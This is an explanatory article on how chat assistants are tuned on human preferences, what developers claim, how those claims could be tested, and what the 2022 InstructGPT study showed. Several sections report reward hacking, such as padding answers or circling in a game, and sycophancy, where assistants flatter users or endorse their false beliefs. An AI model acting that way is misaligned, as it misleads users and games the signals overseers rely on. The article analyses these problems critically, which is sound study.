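# Human preference fine-tuning in deployed AI assistants: what developers claim and what the evidence shows about meeting users' expectations

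## How assistants are tuned on human preferences, and what users may expect of them

Preference fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on judgements of which answers people prefer. Developers use it late in the training of chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), gained wide attention when ChatGPT was released in late 2022. Developers turned to this training because much of what people want from an answer, such as tact or the right amount of detail, is easy to recognise but hard to write down as a rule. They say it makes assistants more helpful and closer to what people want. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of how the training works and some care over the word "want", since a reply can please someone without being true or doing them any good later.

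### From continuing text to answering questions

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The resulting base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Given the same prompt, Tülu 3 405B, an assistant made from that base model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

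Supervised fine-tuning produces the first part of that change. Developers collect requests with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers, using the same next-token objective as before. According to Lambert, they used about 10,000 examples for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for later assistants, and about a million for Tülu 3, most of them written by other models. These examples don't show the model which of two passable answers is better.

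### Turning comparisons into a score

To get that information, developers draw two answers to the same prompt from the supervised model and ask a person which is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. The person may choose an answer for its content or its style. In one of Lambert's examples, a user is panicking about a presentation the next day. A curt reply recommends practice and sleep, while a warmer one acknowledges the stress before giving much the same advice. Someone who picks the warmer reply has shown a preference for its tone, but the data record only which reply the person chose.

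Developers then use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts how well people will like an answer. It is usually a copy of the supervised model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the reward, for a prompt and an answer taken together. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, connects the numbers to the choices. If answer A has reward $r_A$ and answer B has reward $r_B$, then

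$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

If A has a reward of 1.0 and B a reward of 0.5, the difference is 0.5. Since $e^{-0.5}$ is about 0.61, and 1/1.61 is about 0.62, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 62 per cent of the time. Equal rewards would give 50 per cent, and a difference of 2 would give 88 per cent. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 11.0 and 10.5 also give 62 per cent. A high reward therefore predicts that people will prefer an answer to those with lower rewards, but doesn't guarantee that the answer is good.

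Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the observed choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.47 if the person chose A and 0.97 if they chose B, so a more surprising choice changes the scores more. The procedure does not account for the reasons behind a split. A gap of 0.5 results if every judge wavers between the two answers, choosing A 62 per cent of the time, or if 62 per cent of judges firmly prefer A for its warmth and 38 per cent firmly prefer B for its accuracy.

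### Training towards the score

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, the reward signals rate them, and an update makes higher-rated answers more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. That is how OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process for ChatGPT. With nothing to hold it back, the training would push the model towards whatever text scores highest, including strange text unlike anything a person ever judged, where the reward model's predictions are worth little. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the notation of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, training looks for the model π that maximises

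$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

Here x is the prompt, y an answer, and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ the model at the start of this stage. The first term is the average reward of the model's answers. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for different answers have moved since the start of this stage, and is zero if they have not moved. The number β is the strength of optimisation. A larger β reduces the penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\text{base}}$, so training gives more weight to reward.

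In what follows, a larger β means stronger optimisation. Many technical papers use β for the inverse of this quantity. Lambert multiplies the penalty by β, as do Rafailov and colleagues, so a larger β in their equations keeps the model closer to its starting point.

The objective has an exact solution, which real training only approximates. Each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by $e^{\beta r}$. If the starting model gives each of the two answers above half the time, then at β = 1 the trained model gives A 62 per cent of the time, which happens to match the split among people. At β = 4 it gives A 88 per cent of the time, and at β = 10 more than 99 per cent, so a mild majority preference among people becomes near-uniform behaviour in the model. Shapira and colleagues build on this solution to work out when training makes a model agree with its users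 more.

Developers can also use a reward model without training the assistant further. In best-of-N selection, the system generates N candidate answers and returns the one with the highest reward. Raising N has much the same effect as raising β.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has the same objective but is simpler to run. It needs no separate reward model and no loop in which the model writes answers and receives scores. It adjusts the language model directly on a fixed set of judged pairs, raising the probability of each preferred answer and lowering that of the rejected one, both relative to the starting model. Pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly get more weight; the researchers found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. The amount by which training has raised an answer's probability serves as an implicit reward,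 which the Bradley-Terry formula relates to people's choices as before. DPO still trains the model on the judges' choices, so the model learns whatever is good or bad in them.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) used DPO to tune a small Meta model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on pooled ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries. They compared the result with the original model, which Meta had already preference-tuned. Any gain therefore measures what a further round of preference data adds, and is little evidence of how far preference fine-tuning as a whole improves on a model without any. The same caution applies to most comparisons between products.

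### Whose judgements, and what else goes in

The judgements come from several sources, including raters, whom developers pay to compare or score answers, and user signals, which are actions in the product that developers treat as judgements, such as clicking thumbs-up. Anthropic's system card (the technical document published with a release) for its 2026 model Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers. OpenAI has used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward in training ChatGPT, and Anthropic states that the training data of Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include user feedback. Raters typically read both answers with some care, but they may be judging answers to a question that somebody else asked. Users know what they needed, but a thumbs-up rates one answer without comparing it to another, and most people who click it will not have checked anything.

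Judgements also come from AI graders, which are language models that assess answers using guidance written by people. A related technique, Anthropic's Constitutional AI, replaces some judgements with written principles. The model uses these principles to critique and revise its own responses during training, as Fortune (2026) reported when the company published a new version of its constitution.

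Developers also use rewards that don't depend on human preferences. For a mathematics problem or a piece of code, a program can check whether the answer is right and reward the model if it is. Tülu 3, whose developers published the full training recipe, was trained on about a million supervised examples, then about a million preference pairs, and then with reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. Most of the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used checkable problems, and the last stage combined these with reward models of general preferences. OpenAI says it weighs factors including correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published behaviour guidelines and whether users like the answer.

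"Trained on human feedback" therefore refers to only one part of an assistant's training. If this year's assistant is better than last year's, the improvement may come from the feedback, the checkable rewards, or a stronger base model. Lambert thinks the preference stage mostly changes style and improves capability less, but he rejects the idea that post-training as a whole is merely cosmetic.

### Reward hacking and sycophancy

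A reward model only approximates what developers want, and training can exploit the difference. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward through a feature that is associated with approval but is not the quality intended. The term does not imply that the model intends to do this. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes a system trained to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, which scored highly by circling forever and never finished the race. The nearest everyday equivalent in a chat assistant is padding. Longer answers often do contain more useful information, so judges tend to pick them, and a model can learn to add length without adding anything useful.

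Sycophancy is agreeing with, praising or validating a user more than the facts or good judgement support, though some definitions are narrower. Shapira and colleagues study only cases where a model endorses a false belief that the user has signalled, and note that other researchers include emotional validation and undeserved praise for a piece of work. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) defines sycophancy as "unjustified agreement or endorsement" and distinguishes it from empathic support. This distinction is worth keeping because an assistant can comfort a student who has failed an exam without saying that the exam was unfair.

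Sycophancy is a form of reward hacking when judges reward agreement for its own sake. But reward hacking doesn't always involve flattery, since a model can pad its answers to earn a higher reward. A model may also repeat a user's mistake even if it didn't learn to do so from a reward.

### Four senses of meeting a user's expectations

Gabriel distinguishes between aligning an AI system with a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if they were rational and informed, their interests, and moral values. Four senses of meeting expectations matter most for someone using an assistant.

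1. Doing what was asked. The reply carries out the request as the user meant it, neither too literally nor too freely.
2. Being liked at once. The user approves of the reply on reading it.
3. Being what the user would endorse knowing the facts. Their approval would survive learning what is true, so a reply's accuracy counts here whether or not anyone notices it.
4. Leaving the user better off later. Their work, knowledge, relationships or wellbeing gain from the exchange over time.

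A single request can show how these differ. A user has written a plan for a meal-delivery business and intends to put their savings into it. They ask the assistant for an honest opinion but hope for praise. The plan is weak because, by its own figures, each new customer costs £60 to attract and brings in £40 before leaving.

A reply that praises the plan's vision and timing will probably get a thumbs-up, even though the user asked for honesty and did not get it. If the user had asked only for the plan's strengths, the same reply would have followed the instruction, but they would still regret having liked it once they noticed the £20 loss on every customer. A reply that opens with that loss does what the user asked, and most people who understood the figures would want to hear it, but it may well get a thumbs-down.

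Whether the user ends up better off is a separate question. The candid reply may protect their savings, but it may also put them off a business that only needed a higher price, or annoy them enough that they take the plan to a more flattering assistant. If the assistant repairs the plan itself, the result may be correct and welcome, but six months later the user may be unable to defend the numbers to a lender. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, warn that help with a task can leave a false sense of competence. Relying on an assistant is not always a fault, however. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how its assistant should behave, accept reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, and someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming.

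An assistant can please its users without benefiting them. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long experiment in which an AI that sought a relationship with its users improved their mood in the moment more than one that avoided relationships, but did not benefit their long-term wellbeing. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found that people felt better understood by a sycophantic assistant, but that over three weeks its users reported less satisfaction with their real social lives than users of a neutral one.

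Preferences still have some value as evidence. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that they may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adapted to poor circumstances, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) concludes that they can stand in for people's values but are not the proper target of alignment. But if developers override what users say they want because they think something else is better for them, they risk paternalism, which Askell and Carlsmith also tell Claude to avoid. Gabriel adds that even rational, well-informed people can choose things that harm them, so informed endorsement does not guarantee a good outcome either.

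How many of the four senses preference fine-tuning can serve depends on what raters can see. A rater with clear guidelines can tell whether a reply did what the user asked. A rater who works through the meal-delivery figures can reward the candid reply over the flattering one, if the developer pays for the time that takes. Later effects are harder to reward. In the standard set-up, as Lambert describes it, an episode is one prompt and one answer, and the reward is given as soon as the answer is complete. Raters therefore score the reply without having seen the next year's accounts.

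## What developers say about human feedback, and what would test it

Developers write much more about how their assistants should behave than about whose judgements shaped them. Their documents on behaviour set out aims. Testing whether human feedback achieved any of these aims requires restating them as claims that could prove false, then finding a comparison that separates the effect of the feedback from that of the rest of training.

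### What the companies are aiming for

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the spec describes behaviour up to three months ahead of what the models do. In the spec, OpenAI commits to optimising answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. The spec allows a model to infer from hints that a user likes short answers, but the model should depart from truthfulness or objectivity only when explicitly told to. Under the spec, even a white lie told to be warm can count as sycophancy.

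On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models now face situations their instructions don't address, so they also need to understand people's intentions and values. The company also dropped most of its detailed rules on style, as Newsroom America reported in *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), and now wants style to adapt to what people prefer. But it doesn't want a model to adopt a perspective just because it guesses the user would like to hear it.

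Separating matters of taste from unacceptable errors is sensible, but comparisons between answers do not make that distinction. If a rater picks the warmer and less accurate of two answers, nothing in the data shows that the warmth is a matter of taste and the error is unacceptable. A developer has to add that distinction by other means, such as a separate reward for correctness.

One new passage in the Spec comes close to the idea of what a user would endorse if they knew the facts. As quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, it warns equally against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what a person really wants. A model may point out that the user could regret sending an angry email, but the user decides whether to send it. For the meal-delivery plan, that would mean pointing out the £20 loss on each customer and then helping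 with whatever the user chose to do. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the new Spec differs little in substance from the old one. He complains that the answers in many of its new examples are too obvious to help in difficult cases. A difficult case might be a user who has heard every objection to the plan and now asks only for encouragement.

Anthropic's constitution relies more on character than on rules of action, and Mowshowitz thinks this contrast has widened. But its aims for the user are similar, and Askell and Carlsmith also tell Claude not to flatter people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026.

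These documents are statements of intent, and OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Training can lag behind the text, miss rare situations or produce unintended behaviour. When it produces unintended behaviour, OpenAI says it will adjust either the model's behaviour or the Spec until the two agree. Anyone comparing compliance scores over several years therefore needs to know which version of the Spec each score refers to.

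### Whose judgements they say they use

The most direct statement comes from Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta, who write in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that the judgements of annotators following set guidelines may not reflect what everyday users care about. They therefore trained a reward model on the heart reactions that people leave on messages from the Meta AI chatbot. They still used annotators' comparisons to train separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

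OpenAI also trains on its users' thumbs ratings. After withdrawing a ChatGPT update in April 2025, the company promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but did not name a measure of it. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying that the training data for its reasoning model o3 included information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". This could include customers' chats, paid raters' comparisons and researchers' test questions, and the statement does not give the amount of each.

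Anthropic leaves a similar gap. It says only that its training data may include user feedback, so users cannot tell from this statement whether clicking thumbs-up will ever affect a model.

The companies make broad claims about results. OpenAI says that better and more comprehensive reward signals produce better models for ChatGPT. It also reports that compliance with the Spec has risen from model to model on test scenarios it released in March 2026, though it cautions that a small part of the rise comes from judging older models by newer policies. Like any comparison of successive models, this one does not show what human feedback contributed. Meta's researchers make a narrower claim, that training on hearts brings more hearts without sacrificing helpfulness or safety, and they tested it live.

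### What they leave out

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 items of public information about their leading models as of mid-2025. Twelve of the items concern how a company acquired its training data. Five of those twelve bear on human feedback:

- which of the company's products supplied user data for training
- how the company made users aware of this
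- where it got new data made by people
- what instructions it gave those people
- how it paid and protected them, and where they were

Four more items concern the assistant's published rules of behaviour, including its system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before every conversation.

| Company and model | Data acquisition (out of 12) | Behaviour policy (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|
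| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 12 | 4 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 3 | 4 |
| OpenAI, o3 | 1 | 3 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI scored one point out of twelve, so it met at most one of the five items on feedback. xAI and Mistral met none. Every company in the table except IBM and Mistral disclosed far more about how its assistant should behave than about its training data, some of which is human judgement.

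The scores measure only disclosure, so a developer that scored zero may use feedback carefully or not at all. The 2026 models also have newer documentation. IBM's full marks show that a company can publish this information, although IBM sells mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers have more use for such details than consumers do, and so give developers more reason to publish them. They also found that the privacy policies of Google, Meta and xAI do not explain whether or how a deletion request removes a person's data from the training set.

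A developer could get a full score on the index without disclosing how much weight it gives to each reward, because the index has no item for this. OpenAI says that the choice and relative weighting of its reward signals shape the behaviour it gets at the end of training, but its account of those signals doesn't include the weights.

### Four claims in a form that could fail

Developers claim that people prefer the tuned model, that it follows instructions better, that it is more truthful or safer, and that it serves users' real interests. Testing any of these claims requires a comparison model, a population, an outcome and a time span. The statements below are examples with arbitrary numbers.

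| Claim | A testable version |
|---|---|
| People prefer it | In one sitting, most of a random sample of weekly users prefer its answers to their own questions over those of the same model before preference fine-tuning, without knowing which is which. |
| It follows instructions better | On 1,000 requests drawn at random from the product, its first reply meets more of the conditions the user set than the first reply of the same model before tuning. |
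| It is more truthful | In ten-turn conversations on subjects users really ask about, it makes fewer checkable errors than the same model before tuning, including when the user starts from a mistaken belief. |
| It is safer | Over a month of sampled requests, it gives fewer harmful answers than the same model before tuning and refuses no more harmless requests. |
| It serves users' interests | New users who get it for six months, chosen by lot, do better on an outcome fixed in advance than new users who get the version without preference fine-tuning. |

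Truthfulness and safety need separate rows because a model can improve on one and get worse on the other. The clause about harmless requests is needed because a model can avoid giving harmful answers by refusing everything.

Instruction-following is the easiest claim to check when the instructions are explicit. If a user asks for 200 words in French, anyone who reads French can check whether the reply complies. But if a user asks an assistant to "make this sound more professional", only the user can judge whether the reply did what they meant.

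People will disagree about which outcome to use in the last row. For the meal-delivery founder, it might be the money lost after a year, or whether they can defend the figures to a lender without help. A developer could instead choose whether the user came back the next day, but people return to things that do them no good. OpenAI's commitment about time spent in the product has the same problem, because nobody can check it without first deciding which hours benefited the user.

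### Comparing answers

In a blind paired comparison, a person sees two answers to the same prompt, without the models' names, and picks one. Anyone with access to both models can run this test, and the public voting site Chatbot Arena has done so on a large scale. It works better when people judge answers to their own questions, because paid raters judging a stranger's request may care about different things than the person who asked.

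Answer length is the usual complication. If preference fine-tuning has made the answers longer, a win may reflect the extra words. An analyst can add length to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B + \gamma(\ell_A - \ell_B)\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the length of each answer, and $\gamma$ is the effect of length alone, which the analyst estimates from the votes. A win rate of 70 per cent corresponds to a total gap of about 0.85. If length accounts for 0.5 of that, the remaining 0.35 gives a win rate of about 59 per cent between answers of equal length. The adjustment can go too far, because it subtracts a real improvement when a question needs a longer answer.

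### Isolating the training

A win in a paired comparison doesn't show what caused it. The obvious next step is to compare the same model just before and just after preference fine-tuning. Any developer that saves the earlier version can do this. Outsiders can do it only if the developer releases that version or the full training recipe, as happened with Tülu 3. The finished assistant's weights alone are not enough.

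The main threat to this design is that developers may change other things along with preference tuning. The stage a company calls preference tuning may also include rewards for checkable answers, AI graders or new safety data. OpenAI describes testing many small adjustments separately and then combining them into one updated model, so comparing two ChatGPT releases measures the combined effect of all the adjustments.

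A developer can deal with that problem by training several copies of a model from the same starting point and changing only how much one reward counts. Han and colleagues trained three copies this way. They gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three, and gave the predictor of heart reactions a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Any consistent difference between the copies then comes from that last weight, though a developer should repeat the runs to rule out chance.

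Raising the third weight to 0.3 brings the total to 1.3, so helpfulness falls from 70 per cent of the total to 54 per cent even though its own weight hasn't changed. If the third copy is less helpful, the cause may be that hearts reward unhelpful answers, or only that helpfulness has a smaller share of the training. A fourth run, with a weight of 0.3 on a neutral reward, would help distinguish the two explanations.

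Few outsiders could afford this, because one round of Meta's training took 256 high-end processors one to two days for each copy.

Developers can score such copies cheaply with AI graders or reward models, but this introduces a confound. A reward model that helped train a copy will tend to score it highly, whether or not people like its answers. A separate language model is a better grader, but it may also give higher scores to long or confident prose. Only ratings from people who did not contribute to the training data can show that the gain extends beyond the graders.

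### Watching users

An A/B test compares two versions in the live product by randomly assigning users to them. The two groups are then alike on average, so a difference in their behaviour comes from the version. Developers can run these tests, and so can companies that build products on their models. A staged release doesn't support the same inference if users aren't assigned at random. Wan and colleagues quote Google's account of its staged releases, which may start with a small part of the user base, such as subscribers to Gemini Ultra. If those subscribers are happier with a new model than other users are with the old one, the reason may be that paying users differ from non-paying users.

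The data a company records determines what an A/B test can detect. OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Ratings come from a small and unusual minority. Han and colleagues report that about 0.1 per cent of Meta AI's messages receive a heart, and that the hearts cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing. A new version that improves those conversations could therefore gain hearts even if it gets worse at helping with tax forms. Side-by-side choices avoid part of this problem because the product prompts users to choose, but users can skip the prompt.

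A developer can also audit the preference data by having auditors check the answers in a sample of judged pairs. When one answer is right and the other wrong, the auditors count how often the judge chose the wrong one. They also count how often the judge chose the answer that agreed with the user when only one did. The audit requires no new training or users, but it does require access to the data, which outsiders rarely have.

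An audit shows what the training rewarded, but one of the other tests is needed to find out whether the model learned it. The auditors also need to know who the judges were. If most were paid raters following written instructions, a preference for caution may come from the instructions, and users might not share it. If the judges were AI graders, the audit describes the guidance people wrote for them.

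None of these designs tests the claim about users' real interests. To test it, researchers have to randomly assign people to different versions of an assistant and later measure outcomes outside the chat, such as mood, friendships, finances or the quality of work done without help. Universities can run such trials, and Wan and colleagues found that five companies, including Anthropic, Google and Meta, disclosed programs that give outside researchers free access to their models.

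Outside researchers usually test a model through its API, the interface that lets other programs use it, without the product's own system prompt. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT combines the model with memory, custom instructions and monitoring. A trial through the API may therefore miss an effect that those parts cause, or find one that they would have prevented. Developers also seldom offer a version of an assistant without preference fine-tuning. Researchers can still test whether an assistant helps people, or whether prompting it to flatter them does harm. To test preference fine-tuning itself, they need the developer's cooperation or an open model that they tune themselves.

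### A win rate of 70 per cent

All these designs produce averages, and an average can hide a group of users for whom the change made the assistant worse. Suppose a developer tunes its assistant to be warmer and more talkative, and 1,000 users each compare the new version with the old one ten times. If 700 users choose the new version every time and 300 choose the old one every time, the new version wins 70 per cent of the comparisons. The developer could truthfully report a large preference for the update, but moving everyone to it would give 300 people an assistant they consistently like less.

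The same 70 per cent could arise if every user chose the new version about seven times in ten, depending on the question, in which case nobody would lose overall. One choice from each person could not distinguish this from a split in which 300 of 1,000 users always choose the old version, but ten choices could. A user who chose the new version seven times in ten would have about six chances in a million of picking the old one ten times in a row, so chance could not explain 300 users doing so.

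The result also depends on whether the developer counts people or messages. If the 300 are heavy users who send three times as many messages as the others, the old version would win 900 of every 1,600 messages, and the new version's win rate would drop to 44 per cent. The win rate also doesn't measure how strongly users feel. If each of the 700 gains one point of satisfaction and each of the 300 loses three, total satisfaction falls by 200 points.

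Feedback collected after the change can make users look less divided than they were. If half of the 300 users who prefer the old version stop using the assistant, 82 per cent of the remaining 850 will prefer the new one, though nobody has changed their mind. Further training on the pooled votes would make the model use the new manner even more often. If the model starts out using the two manners equally often, a 70 per cent preference and an optimisation strength of β = 4 would lead it to use the majority's manner about 97 per cent of the time.

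OpenAI acknowledges part of this problem, writing that with 500 million weekly users a single default can't capture every preference. Thirty per cent of those users would be 150 million people. Letting users choose between versions would give both groups in the example what they like. But if the 300 preferred the old version because it made fewer mistakes, that choice would not help the 700.

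## The InstructGPT study of 2022

Developers' claim that human feedback makes assistants do what users want goes back to OpenAI's January 2022 announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*. It introduced InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI described as "much better at following user intentions" than GPT-3, the 2020 model on which they were based. The detailed evidence came in March in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), and consisted mainly of judgements by paid raters rather than by the users themselves.

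### The raters and the prompts

The researchers hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers by quality. The researchers looked for roughly 75 per cent agreement with their own choices, so the test favoured people who already judged answers much as OpenAI's staff did. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate requests and named the cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise offensive speech. Of the 19 raters who later answered a survey about themselves, three-quarters were under 35, almost nine in ten had a degree, and Filipinos and Bangladeshis each outnumbered Americans.

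The raters worked from written instructions and could ask the researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room. While producing training data, they were told to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations, they were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks. InstructGPT was therefore trained on one set of priorities and evaluated on another, which makes its results somewhat more impressive. The preferences reported in the study also reflect the particular instructions the raters followed.

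Most prompts came from customers trying out an earlier InstructGPT model in OpenAI's Playground, a web page for experimenting with its models. A notice told them that OpenAI could train on what they typed. Nearly half the prompts asked for a piece of writing, such as a story or an advert, and only 8 per cent were chat. More than 96 per cent were in English. The researchers took the test prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training.

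### What the raters preferred

Ouyang and colleagues trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. At each size the main comparison was between four versions:

- GPT-3 itself
- GPT-3 with a crafted prompt, a passage placed before each request to get it to follow instructions
- a supervised model, which is GPT-3 fine-tuned on raters' own answers to about 13,000 prompts
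- InstructGPT, trained with RLHF using a reward model learned from raters' rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts

For each prompt, a rater scored every answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it had made something up. The rater then ranked the answers from best to worst, with ties allowed.

At the largest model size, raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons, with a margin of error of 3 points. When GPT-3 was given the crafted prompt, which had taken a researcher an hour to find, the figure fell to 71 per cent, with a margin of error of 4 points. The prompt thus reduced the odds in InstructGPT's favour from almost 6 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1. In the study's best-known result, raters also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is more than 100 times its size.

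GPT-3 was a weak baseline because it often did not attempt the task. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more story prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story. The researchers worried that prompts written for InstructGPT put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so they repeated the test on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results hardly changed.

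Any two raters agreed on about 73 per cent of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group from the same suppliers, who took no screening test and produced no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT about as often as the first group did, and its members agreed with one another 77 per cent of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of the raters whose data they were trained on with 72 per cent accuracy, and those of other raters with 70 per cent. InstructGPT had evidently learned more than the quirks of 40 people. But both groups were contractors judging strangers' requests, so their agreement is weak evidence of what the customers thought.

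### What each stage of training contributed

The 85 per cent combines the effects of the supervised and preference stages. The best estimate of what the preference stage added is InstructGPT's 73 per cent win rate against the supervised model of the same size.

Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the preference judgements. The researchers trained the supervised model for 16 passes through the demonstrations, but started RLHF from a different copy that had made only two passes, with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in. The prompts differed too. Raters wrote almost nine in ten of the prompts in the supervised data, whereas customers wrote four in five of those used to train the reward model. Since the test prompts came from customers, part of InstructGPT's advantage may be due to training on more realistic requests.

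By OpenAI's figures, the supervised stage removed most of GPT-3's invented facts and the preference stage brought some back. The researchers counted inventions on tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, such as summaries. A table in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* gives rates of 41 per cent for GPT-3, 8 per cent for the supervised model and 17 per cent for InstructGPT. The paper gives the same figure for GPT-3 but 21 per cent for InstructGPT. One possible reason for the pattern is that the raters' demonstrations were short, so a model imitating them had less room to invent. Another is that raters put helpfulness first when they ranked the training answers. These tasks made up only about 12 per cent of the test prompts, so raters could prefer InstructGPT overall without preferring its summaries.

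The paper's automatic tests of the largest models also gave mixed results. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. The last four rows show scores on standard language benchmarks without worked examples, where higher is better.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised | RLHF | RLHF with original text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: true and informative answers | 25% | 27% | 75% | 69% |
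| Toxicity when told to be respectful (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| SQuADv2: reading comprehension | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP: reading and reasoning with numbers | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag: choosing a sensible continuation | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

Nearly all the gain on TruthfulQA came from the preference stage. The researchers acknowledge that the automatic scores exaggerate this gain, and they describe the improvement found by human judges as small but significant. The reduction in toxicity came almost entirely from the supervised stage, and it depended on telling the model to be respectful. Without that instruction, InstructGPT was about as toxic as GPT-3, and it was more toxic when asked for biased and offensive text. It did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

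RLHF alone lowered the scores on all four benchmarks, an effect the researchers call an "alignment tax". To reduce it, they kept training the model on some of GPT-3's original training text during reinforcement learning, and the version they call InstructGPT includes this step. This recovered much of the loss in reading comprehension and translation and raised the HellaSwag score above its starting point. Most of the loss on DROP had come from the supervised stage, and the added training did not undo it. In tests on the smallest model, making the penalty for moving away from the starting model 100 times stronger did not fix the losses.

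### Whose intent the model followed

When instructions are explicit, raters' preference for a model is fairly good evidence that it follows users' intent. InstructGPT kept to stated limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs, more often than GPT-3 did, and any rater could check that. Its performance still dropped when a request contained several conditions at once.

Raters' preferences are less reliable evidence of users' preferences when raters have to guess what the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a rater could misread a prompt, and raters marked the intent of about 8 per cent of test prompts as unclear. Raters also couldn't see where an answer would be used. For example, a customer testing a slogan and a teacher collecting examples of bad slogans might type the same request.

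The researchers' own wishes influenced the model through the instructions they gave raters. When the researchers asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed factors such as what the pumpkin is made of. They suspect that it hedged partly because they had told raters to reward "epistemic humility", meaning openness about uncertainty. Most people asking that question would rather hear that the pumpkin will be smashed. *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022), a critical reading of OpenAI's method, points out that the company had to train the raters before it could use their feedback to train the model.

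Ouyang and colleagues write that they aligned the model to the preferences of their raters, who were following the researchers' instructions, on prompts chosen by OpenAI's customers. Those customers came off a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. Their goals could also differ from those of the people who used their products; a business might want a chatbot that keeps people on its platform for longer. The researchers say they are not claiming that any of these groups is the right source of preferences. Their evidence supports the claim that human feedback can bring a model much closer to what a particular group of raters, given particular instructions, will prefer, which is narrower than the claim in OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI could have asked its customers whether they agreed with the raters, but the study reports only the raters' judgments.

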